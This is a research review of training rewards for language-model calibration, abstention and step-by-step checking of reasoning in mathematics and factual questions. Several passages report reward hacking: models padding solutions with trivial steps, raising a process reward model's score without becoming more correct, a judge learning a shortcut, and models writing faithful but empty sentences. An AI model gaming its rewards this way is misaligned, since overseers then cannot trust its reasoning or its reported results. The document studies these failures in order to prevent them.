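| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
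|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other datasets. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on those other datasets without making the model more accurate. Training with RLCR on mathematics also left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% against 72.9%, and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On five other datasets, though, the RLCR model trained on mathematics was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, at 50.9% against 52.5%.

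A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. One that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have no calibration error. A better measure of this ability is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For RLCR, the figure was 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the six other datasets. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored 50% on both, which is chance. RLCR's confidence therefore carries some information about whether individual answers are correct. It carries about as much on unfamiliar datasets, which a cue specific to HotpotQA wouldn't explain.

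In RLCR, the reward improves calibration more than the reasoning about uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR-trained model to skip that reasoning, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking a model trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward to reason about uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The model trained with RLCR still answers 38% of the HotpotQA questions incorrectly. A wrong answer is still a fabrication unless the model states low confidence and the user sees it. On unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence differs from accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, so answers with a stated confidence of 80% could be right only about 60% of the time. This makes it unreliable to filter answers by a confidence cutoff. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

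Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward to fix collapse. The model has to answer every question during training, so it can't learn to stop answering, and software applies the threshold only when the model is in use. They also prove that the reward for correctness should have more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, as in RLCR, a model that accurately reports its chance *q* of being right has an expected reward of *q*². This is nearly flat close to zero, so when *q* is low, the model gains almost nothing from a small improvement.

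With twice the weight on correctness, the 1.5B model that had stopped answering under the penalty rule improved from 43% to 69% accuracy. Its confidence cleared the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%. In a single run with the 7B model, confidence cleared the threshold on 98% of questions, and accuracy was 94%. But Che and colleagues used a small classifier to read the confidence from the network's internal activity, and didn't test whether the model could learn to express this confidence in words.

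## Step-level supervision in mathematics, where it began

The rewards for abstaining and for honest confidence depend only on whether the final answer is right, even though the reasoning behind it can also contain false statements. Much of the early work on grading each step used mathematics, where a competent reader can check a step without looking anything up.

### Right answers from false steps

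Suppose a café buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 24 of the eggs. Asked how many are left, a model writes:

1. The café bought 5 × 12 = 50 eggs.
2. 50 − 24 = 36.
3. So 36 eggs are left.

The answer is right, because 60 − 24 = 36. But the total in step 1 is 10 too low and the result in step 2 is 10 too high, so the errors cancel. Outcome supervision gives this solution full reward. GRPO then reinforces every word of it equally, which makes both false statements more likely. With other numbers the errors might not cancel, and even here a reader who wants to know how many eggs the café bought gets a false figure.

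*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the case of a model that was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. Its answer, 12, was right. The model had been trained only on whether its final answers were correct, so its training did not penalize the false statement.

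*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that still reach correct answers to frontier science questions by shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and then verifying it. The paper conjectures that final-answer rewards encourage this. Under such a reward, guessing and checking is always a better strategy than giving up, and a correct answer found by a lucky search receives the same reward as one that was derived.

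### The first comparison, on school problems

Uesato's team at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. One version imitated complete worked solutions, which the researchers count as process supervision because every step has a target to match. Another version started from five examples in its prompt, wrote its own solutions, and trained on the ones that reached the right answer.

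At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The system then chose one by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model. For each of ten systems, people checked 200 solutions with correct answers and marked the first major mistake, if there was one.

| Training | Choice among samples | Wrong final answer | False step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
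| Final-answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final-answer reward | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Score from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With majority voting, the model trained on final answers and the model trained to imitate worked solutions gave almost the same number of wrong answers, so grading only the answers would have missed most of the difference between them. The model trained on final answers reached a right answer through false steps on about 15 of every 100 problems, compared with about 9 for the model that imitated worked solutions.

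The reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts only mistakes both raters marked, and 31.7%, which counts mistakes at least one rater marked. For the imitation model, these figures are 4.8% and 18.0%, so the two models' ranges overlap a good deal.

The model in the last row of the table used no worked solutions or human step labels apart from the five examples in its prompt, yet its reasoning was nearly as good as that of the models that trained on them. Uesato and colleagues traced this to the outcome reward model, which they had trained to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with those outcome labels 77% of the time, but with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally.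 They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other settings, such as an assistant rated on user satisfaction, bad behavior can improve the outcome.

The reward models also helped in deciding when to abstain. When the imitation model with a process reward model skipped the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Per hundred problems, it gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones. Skipping 30% of problems at random would have removed only about 4 wrong answers.

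### How a process reward model learns and scores

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with each step on its own line. Human labelers then marked each step:

- Positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress
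- Neutral if it met the same conditions but made no progress
- Negative otherwise

Labelers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, so that they would not favor one route to the answer. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. In the egg problem, a labeler would have marked step 1 negative and stopped there. Stopping early keeps labeling costs down and spares labelers from deciding whether a step that follows correctly from a false one is itself correct.

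The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI mostly showed labelers solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since each had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a simulation, labeling random solutions took about 2.6 times as much data as this approach. Because OpenAI favored wrong solutions, only about 14% of those in the dataset reached the correct answer, so it can't contain many cases like the egg problem.

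To train a PRM, OpenAI fine-tuned a language model to predict the human label at the end of each step. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is acceptable:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T.

A three-step solution scores 0.86 if each step has a probability of 0.95. If the PRM gave the three egg steps 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, that solution would score 0.018, even though its answer is correct. Multiplying the probabilities means that any doubtful step lowers the score, but it also puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage. Twenty steps at 0.95 each score 0.36. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product changed the results by less than a point.

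The main experiment used these scores to select among finished solutions. For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, each method picked one, and a program checked its final answer. A second test used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each.

| | PRM | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best of 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
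| Recent exams, best of 100 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. Their experiment shows that a PRM is better at picking a good solution from many, but not what a model would learn to write if the PRM's score were its reward. A problem also counted as solved if the selected solution's final answer was right, so the 78.2% could include solutions with false steps. Uesato's smaller study did measure reasoning errors directly.

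The two reward models in the main experiment also differed in their training data. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the process reward model (PRM) had solutions chosen to be difficult. For a fairer test, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM in place of human labelers. The models trained on step labels still performed clearly best. Models trained on whole-solution labels, which marked a solution wrong if the large PRM found a bad step, came second, and models trained on final-answer checks came last. The gap between the two outcome methods measures the harm done by solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

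The small-scale tests also help reconcile the two studies. A little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches DeepMind's finding, but process supervision did better as the number of step labels grew.

Both studies are now out of date as measures of what models can do. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 80% of MATH problems by majority vote over only eight samples.

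### From wrong algebra to invented facts

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI presented the work to the public as progress on hallucination. It described logical mistakes as "often called hallucinations" and its reward models as a way to detect them. A false step stated with confidence fits the definition of a fabrication, but the experiments covered mathematics and some science exams, all with checkable answers, and measured the share of correct final answers.

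A labeler can reject a step like "5 × 12 = 50" using only the problem and the rules of arithmetic. Checking a claim like "She was born in 1983" takes a source, and without one the labeler can judge only whether the claim sounds likely. A PRM trained on labels made without sources would have the same weakness as a reward model trained on hurried raters' judgments. Step rewards for facts therefore require something to check the steps against, such as documents.

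The experiment also did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. The selection procedure always returned one of the 1,860 solutions, even if all were wrong.

The announcement also opens by saying that OpenAI trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Most readers would take this to mean the model that writes the solutions, but in the paper the step labels trained only the reward model. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. It was reasonable in 2023 to hypothesize that they would extend to facts about the world, but this work had not tested that.

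### Step labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels, so many later projects estimated step labels from whether final answers were correct. The usual method takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and scores the latest step by how often the finished solutions reach the right answer.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "process reward model" (PRM) for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and others for one that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The two can disagree. A capable model may notice and correct a false step such as "5 × 12 = 50", so that step gets a high score under the second definition. A correct first step on a hard problem gets a low score under the same definition if the model can rarely finish from there.

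ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first false step in a solution, or recognize that there is none. In the results collected by Fan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on OpenAI's human labels scored an F1 of 56.5. The same model trained on estimated labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset scored 28.9. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a second result also counts against estimated labels. A newer 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 when simply asked to check the steps, and 61.7 after training on estimated labels with a method designed to reduce their noise.

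Estimated labels can still make a sound reward if developers reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success, which is called its advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this leads to the same best policy as rewarding success itself, while rewarding the chance of success after each step can lead to a worse one. For example, if a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem and adds a line that restates the question, the chance stays at 90%. The line earns nothing if the reward is the advantage, but 0.9 if the reward is the chance of success. Over a whole solution, the advantages add up to the final result minus the chance at the start, however many lines the model writes.

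This removes the incentive to pad, but it doesn't expose cancelling errors. If step 1 of the egg problem lowers the chance of success and step 2 restores it, step 2 gets a large positive reward for an incorrect subtraction.

### Whether outcomes alone are harder to learn from

Lightman's explanation for the PRM's success was that step labels show where a solution went wrong, while a wrong answer shows only that it did. The main theorem by Jia and colleagues challenges the idea that this makes outcome supervision fundamentally harder. Suppose researchers have *n* solutions of *H* steps each, with only a total score for each solution. They can fit a function that divides each total among the steps. When this function is used to estimate how well some new policy would do, the error is at most on the order of

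*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|ℛ|/δ) / *n*).

Here |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and *C* is a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the new policy takes any given step in a given situation than the policy that produced the data. If *C* stays fixed, a tenfold increase in the number of steps multiplies the error by about 32. This growth is steep, but slower than the exponential growth many people had expected.

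The theorem has limited implications for language models. It assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards. If each correct step were worth a third of a point, the egg solution would deserve a third of a point, but a final-answer check gives it 1. Putting the whole reward on the last step would make the theorem apply, but only to getting right answers. The theorem is about how much data learning requires, not whether an answer check can detect false reasoning.

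The other difficulty is coverage. When a model writes text, its situation at each point includes everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word are in different situations from then on. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that coverage of steps then becomes coverage of whole solutions, which can worsen exponentially with length.

Theorists later found cases where step rewards do have a large advantage. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that gathers its own data. They give an efficient method for learning from outcomes under a similar coverage condition, but they also construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require exponentially more data than step rewards. The exponent is the number of dimensions in the reward function, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of steps.

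*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models reasoning as a chain in which each step obscures the evidence about earlier ones, so the signal an outcome carries about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between them. Sampling more solutions from the same starting point gives limited help if their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, even thousands of samples carry no more information than 10 independent ones.

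Emadi also shows why adding up step scores is risky. A 100-step argument in which each step has a 99% chance of being correct contains 99 correct steps on average, but has only about a 37% chance of being correct throughout. A model rewarded for the average would look nearly perfect even though most of its arguments contained an error.

These results don't establish how much step labels help a particular language model, because the coverage and blurring in its reasoning are hard to measure. The theory does separate two reasons for wanting step labels. They may make learning faster, though the theorems give reason to doubt this. They can also penalize false steps that lead to right answers, which outcome rewards can't do with any amount of data.

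### Steps that satisfy the judge

Once a PRM's score becomes the reward, the model can raise it by writing steps that the PRM rates highly, whether or not they are correct. Even the PRM trained on human labels missed some errors. In one of Lightman's examples, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a step that counts 5 favorable cases, one for each color, but there are 10, because Bob has two balls of the color he received. Selecting from a fixed set of solutions will only sometimes turn up an error like this, but reinforcement learning would make it more common.

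The method of combining step scores determines which tricks raise a model's reward. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of one reward came from the average step score and the rest from a verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to split simple operations, such as basic additions, into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on. Extra correct steps raise the average score without fixing any errors. If one step is wrong, 95% of the steps are correct in a 19-step solution, compared with 97% in a 39-step solution.

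Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI did, instead encourages the model to write as few steps as possible. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, cites studies that found both unnecessary correct steps and extremely short solutions, without any gain in accuracy.

Some step rewards failed even when the model wasn't obviously exploiting them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested step rewards from language model judges, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from the model's own uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. Rewards that looked plausible for linear algebra differed greatly from those that suited logical inference.

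### Using step scores only when every answer fails

A verifier, a program that checks the final answer, is much harder to exploit than a PRM. But with a verifier alone, GRPO provides no training signal when all samples for a problem are wrong. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight samples in a group will be wrong 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only for such groups.

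If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate trains on the verifier's result alone. If every answer is wrong, it uses a PRM. Each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a step that leads into good reasoning gets a higher total than one that doesn't. The method then compares these sums within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, so a habit that raises every sum equally brings no advantage.

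The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the plain average of the six accuracies.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Verifier, with the product of step scores when all answers fail | 26.7% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

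Replacing the verifier with a PRM lowered the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. Using the PRM only on failed groups reversed this loss, whichever way the step scores were combined, but the further gain over the verifier alone is modest. Agrawal's team reports average improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. The largest relative gain for the 7-billion-parameter model, about 50% on the AIME competition, comes from solving three problems out of 30 instead of two.

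VeriGate also reduced reward hacking. On problems that the models almost never solved, training on the product of step scores raised those scores without improving correctness. The resulting solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM used as the reward but 0.03 from a second PRM not used in training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. These results are weak evidence of better reasoning, which is how Agrawal and colleagues interpret them, because fewer than 2% of the answers were correct under either method and the second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, learned from estimated labels.

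VeriGate uses step scores to get more right answers from hard problems. It doesn't address the problem that first motivated step-level supervision, which is false reasoning that leads to a right answer. If the egg solution appears in a group with some wrong answers, the verifier marks it correct, the PRM isn't used, and training reinforces both false steps.

### Step checking learned from outcomes

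Fan and colleagues use outcome rewards to train a model that judges solutions, rather than the model that writes them. In their method, TIPS, the judge reads a finished solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend directly on the step labels, but GRPO reinforces the whole response, and a judge that checks the steps carefully should predict the outcome better.

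With only 3,200 solutions, this training raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 63.8 to 77.7. A version that reasons at greater length rose from 60.3 to 85.2. It scored higher than a 72-billion-parameter PRM (78.3) and GPT-5.4 prompted as a judge (79.4), but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). The gain depended largely on the written reasoning. When the researchers had the first model output labels without it, training added only 0.7 points.

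The result extends DeepMind's finding from 2022 that an outcome reward model had learned to recognize correct steps. Fan and colleagues also offer an explanation in terms of information:

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*_e) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

The left side measures how much the written reasoning *Z* reveals about the true step labels *Y*, beyond what the model's internal representation *R* contained before the model started reasoning. On the right, the first term is the initial uncertainty about the outcome *D*. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate *P*_e, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

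Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip (1 bit of uncertainty) and the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If someone who knew every step label would still mispredict the outcome 10% of the time, this minimum drops to 0.06 bits.

Some of that remaining uncertainty comes from errors that cancel out and leave the final answer correct. A judge that spots "5 × 12 = 50" and therefore predicts a wrong answer earns nothing, while one that overlooks both mistakes earns the point. TIPS works in mathematics because such cases are uncommon there. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, the model often fails because it never did something it needed to do, which no single step reveals. The average gains in finding the first error on those tasks were only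 2.5 to 5.4 points.

The judge can also learn a shortcut. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ability to find false steps peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

Better step checking also did little to improve the choice among solutions, the task on which OpenAI had tested its PRM. After TIPS, the longer-reasoning judge's ProcessBench score was 25 points higher, but when it chose among eight solutions to each problem, its average accuracy over five test sets rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Majority voting reached 67.8%, and choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have reached 78.1%.

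## Step-level supervision applied to facts

Outside mathematics, a reasoning step is usually a sentence about the world, and judging it takes evidence. Suppose a user asks which of two novelists, Ada Brandt and Karl Moser, was born first, and a model writes:

1. Brandt was born in 1931.
2. Brandt wrote her first novel in Vienna.
3. Moser was born in 1940.
4. So Brandt was born first.

Suppose also that Brandt was really born in 1935 and that the rest is true. Outcome supervision rewards all four sentences because the answer is right. A checker can catch the false date only with a source that gives Brandt's year of birth. The same source might confirm step 2, so a reward for true sentences would also reward that step, even though it is irrelevant to the question. Step 4 may not appear in any source, so the checker may have to work out that it follows from the two dates.

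### Fabrication after training on answers alone

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers have mostly trained them by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and code. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (first released as *The Hallucination Dilemma*), Li and Ng (2025) compared six of these models with non-reasoning models from the same families on three hallucination tests. The reasoning models did worse on all three. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval, where a model has to pick the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 52% and V3 71%.

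Fabrication probably doesn't explain all of the difference. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 12% on HaluEval, where guessing would score about 50%, so the test probably counted unfinished or badly formatted replies as hallucinations. Four of the six reasoning models were also trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own.

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from a false step in the reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was correct but the final answer didn't match it. In others, R1 reached the right answer and then changed it after further reasoning.

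Their theoretical analysis gives three reasons why a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one might cause this. The first is unstable updates. Let *p* be the chance that a sampled answer is right. Only right answers change the model, so the average update is proportional to *p* and the variance of the updates to *p*(1 − *p*). Relative to the square of the average, the variance is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1 when *p* is 50% and 99 when *p* is 1%. On hard questions, the model therefore goes long stretches with no signal and occasionally makes a large jump. The second reason is randomness, because a model that is rarely right has to keep trying varied answers to find a right one. The third is that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer, because if it gives that answer every time, its reward is always zero and never moves it away.

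The analysis leaves out GRPO's comparison of samples within a group, which makes a wrong answer less likely whenever another sample is right. It is also a better explanation of why training fails to remove existing errors than of why a model would start making new ones.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that training a model to reason can raise or lower its factual accuracy, depending on the training recipe. Four models trained with both fine-tuning on long reasoning and reinforcement learning were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Three models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost 6 to 30 points on TriviaQA. Models trained only to imitate a stronger model's reasoning also lost accuracy when their scores on the two tests were averaged. The models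 with incomplete training more often repeated the same flawed idea in new words and gave answers that didn't match their reasoning.

The two studies disagree even when they compare the same two models. In Yao's results, R1 beat V3 on both tests, scoring 28.5% to 23.8% on SimpleQA. Differences between the tests can explain much of the disagreement, since SimpleQA and TriviaQA measure recall, while TruthfulQA measures resistance to popular misconceptions. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy. Reinforcement learning tends to make models refuse less, so a model could give more right answers and also more wrong ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the question as unsettled for models with complete training.

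Better evidence comes from studies that tested the same model before and after training. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, and all three scored higher on HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) also tracked the reasoning. As they trained a small model with GRPO, rewarding only its answers, its answers to questions about news articles became more faithful to the articles, but its reasoning became less faithful. Training on answers therefore doesn't always make the answers worse, but better answers can hide a decline in the reasoning.

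### Changing the reward sentence by sentence

Li and Ng's remedy is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). They took 2,000 questions that require combining several facts, from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, along with the Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. They mixed in about 8,000 mathematics problems with an ordinary answer reward. For the factual questions, a small checking model called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passages. A sentence scores *f* = 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The whole response earns

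reward = *a* + (*f*₁ + … + *f*_N)/*N*,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *N* is the number of sentences. The novelist response has scores of −1, 1, 1 and 1, so it earns 1.5. With the correct date it would earn 2.

GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage *A* for each response, which is positive if the response did better than its group. FSPO then adjusts *A* for each sentence:

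- Words in a supported sentence get +|*A*|.
- Words in a contradicted sentence get −|*A*|.
- Words in other sentences, such as "Wait, let me check", keep *A*.

If the novelist response has an advantage of 0.8, training reinforces the other three sentences with a weight of 0.8 and penalizes the false date with the same weight. FSPO thus penalizes false steps even when they lead to right answers. It also reinforces true sentences in a response with a wrong answer.

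The reward doesn't account for relevance, so adding irrelevant true statements raises it. Without the sentence about Vienna, the novelist response would score 1.33 instead of 1.5. Li and Ng found that responses were about as long as with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that padding didn't become widespread in their runs.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO raised its score from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval, and from 65% to 90% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In Li and Ng's training curves for this model, FSPO also stayed ahead of ordinary GRPO on HaluEval and a mathematics test. HaluEval scores stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual training questions, and with 8,000 the mathematics scores fell.

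FSPO's advantage over GRPO was much less consistent when other researchers reran the method. Hu and colleagues tested it on three other models and found that it beat GRPO in six of nine factual comparisons, by at most 3.6 points. Its worst result was on TruthfulQA, where it trailed GRPO by 5.4 points.

### Checking the facts but rewarding the whole response

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, split the reasoning into atomic facts, as FActScore does with biographies. GPT-4o-mini checks each fact against entries retrieved from a knowledge base. The reward has three parts:

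reward = format + answer + (supported facts / all facts).

The format part is 1 if the response has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. The answer part is 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If each sentence counts as one fact, the novelist response scores 1 + 2 + 0.75 = 3.75, and a version with the correct date scores 4. Unlike FSPO, KnowRL doesn't adjust the advantage for each sentence, so training reinforces the false date whenever 3.75 is above the group's average.

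The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the other Skywork-OR1, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. They report that the distilled model's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 20 percentage points. The table separates the effects of the parts of the reward on this model. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals on 300 questions.

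| Reward | SimpleQA | ChineseSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2 / 78 / 20 | 6 / 68 / 26 |
| Format | 2 / 74 / 24 | 6 / 74 / 20 |
| Format and facts | 2 / 81 / 17 | 7 / 75 / 17 |
| Format and answer | 2 / 61 / 37 | 4 / 41 / 55 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 2 / 58 / 41 | 7 / 58 / 35 |
| All three, but −1 for refusing | 1 / 79 / 20 | 7 / 84 / 9 |

Ren and colleagues attribute the improvement to supervising the reasoning, but the table suggests that it came from the reward for refusing. Using the fact reward without the answer reward slightly increased wrong answers on both tests. Adding the fact reward to the other two parts of the reward cut wrong answers by 3 points on SimpleQA but raised them by 17 points on ChineseSimpleQA. Most of the benefit disappeared when a refusal was penalized as much as a wrong answer.

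Under KnowRL's scores, a model does better by answering than by refusing only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds. Adding a penalty for refusing lowers that threshold to zero, so even an unlikely guess is expected to score better than a refusal. In the run with this penalty, refusals rose early and then fell as the model learned to guess.

The model got about five of the 300 SimpleQA questions (2%) right both before and after training. Refusing is a good response from a model that can answer so few, and users would see far fewer false answers. But with so few correct answers, the test can't show whether the model learned which questions to refuse.

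The fact reward did seem to help on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. The model trained on format and facts scored 47%, up from 41% before training, while training with the full KnowRL reward lowered the score to 37%.

### Staying faithful to a supplied text

Nie and colleagues study questions that come with a passage containing the answer, and they count a sentence as faithful if the passage supports it. They chose very small models, which often misread the passage even when they answer correctly. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, 67% of answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 were faithful, but only 6% of its reasoning traces contained only faithful sentences.

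Many of those sentences could be harmless asides. To find the ones the answer depended on, the researchers removed sentences one at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became. They then traced back from the most important sentence in the same way to find what it depended on. Even on this path, only 39% of traces had no unfaithful sentences.

To test whether such errors matter when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false sentences. The model got 59% of these wrong. That figure overstates the ordinary risk, because out of every five questions they kept the one that caused the most errors. It still shows that a false step behind a right answer can lead to a wrong answer to a slightly different question.

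Their method, FaithRL, gives every sentence of the reasoning a reward of −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, a sentence gets +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if it doesn't. The four sentences of the novelist response would score −1, +1, +1 and +1. FaithRL penalizes true sentences that lead to a wrong answer, whereas FSPO would reinforce them.

With only these step rewards, the models learned to write sentences that were faithful but added nothing. The researchers therefore penalized repetition. They compared each sentence with all the earlier ones, and if it meant nearly the same thing as one of them, they cut its reward by 0.2 for each time the model had repeated that point. The first repetition earned 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth 0. A separate penalty covered repeated phrases.

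These penalties apply to sentences that repeat earlier ones, but not to irrelevant sentences. The sentence about Vienna would still get its full point, because the text supports it and no earlier sentence resembles it. A model could also get points by copying sentences from the passage.

When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and resamples the rest. The two versions share a beginning, so the difference in their rewards applies only to the parts after the cut. The table gives averages over five sets of questions. Each cell gives the percentage of faithful answers, then accuracy, measured as F1 overlap with the reference answer.

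| | R1 distilled, 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66 / 45 | 81 / 60 | 90 / 69 |
| GRPO, answers only | 77 / 39 | 80 / 64 | 82 / 70 |
| FSPO | 70 / 54 | 82 / 62 | 90 / 69 |
| FaithRL | 80 / 62 | 84 / 65 | 91 / 74 |

Training on answers alone made the largest Qwen model's answers noticeably less faithful, but FaithRL avoided that. FaithRL also reduced the share of unfaithful sentences in the distilled model's reasoning from 21% to 8% on NewsQA questions it answered correctly. This share was measured with a larger Qwen model that was not used to compute the reward, so the drop is unlikely to be only the result of the distilled model learning to fool the checker used in training.

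The improvement depended on resampling as well as the sentence rewards. Without resampling, the distilled model's answers were faithful 67% of the time, barely more than before training and 10 points less than with ordinary GRPO. Removing the penalty for repeated content lowered each measure by less than 2 points.

The method did not increase the compute needed for training. Training Qwen3-1.7B took 29 GPU hours, compared with 36 for ordinary GRPO, because the model generated only about an eighth as much text.

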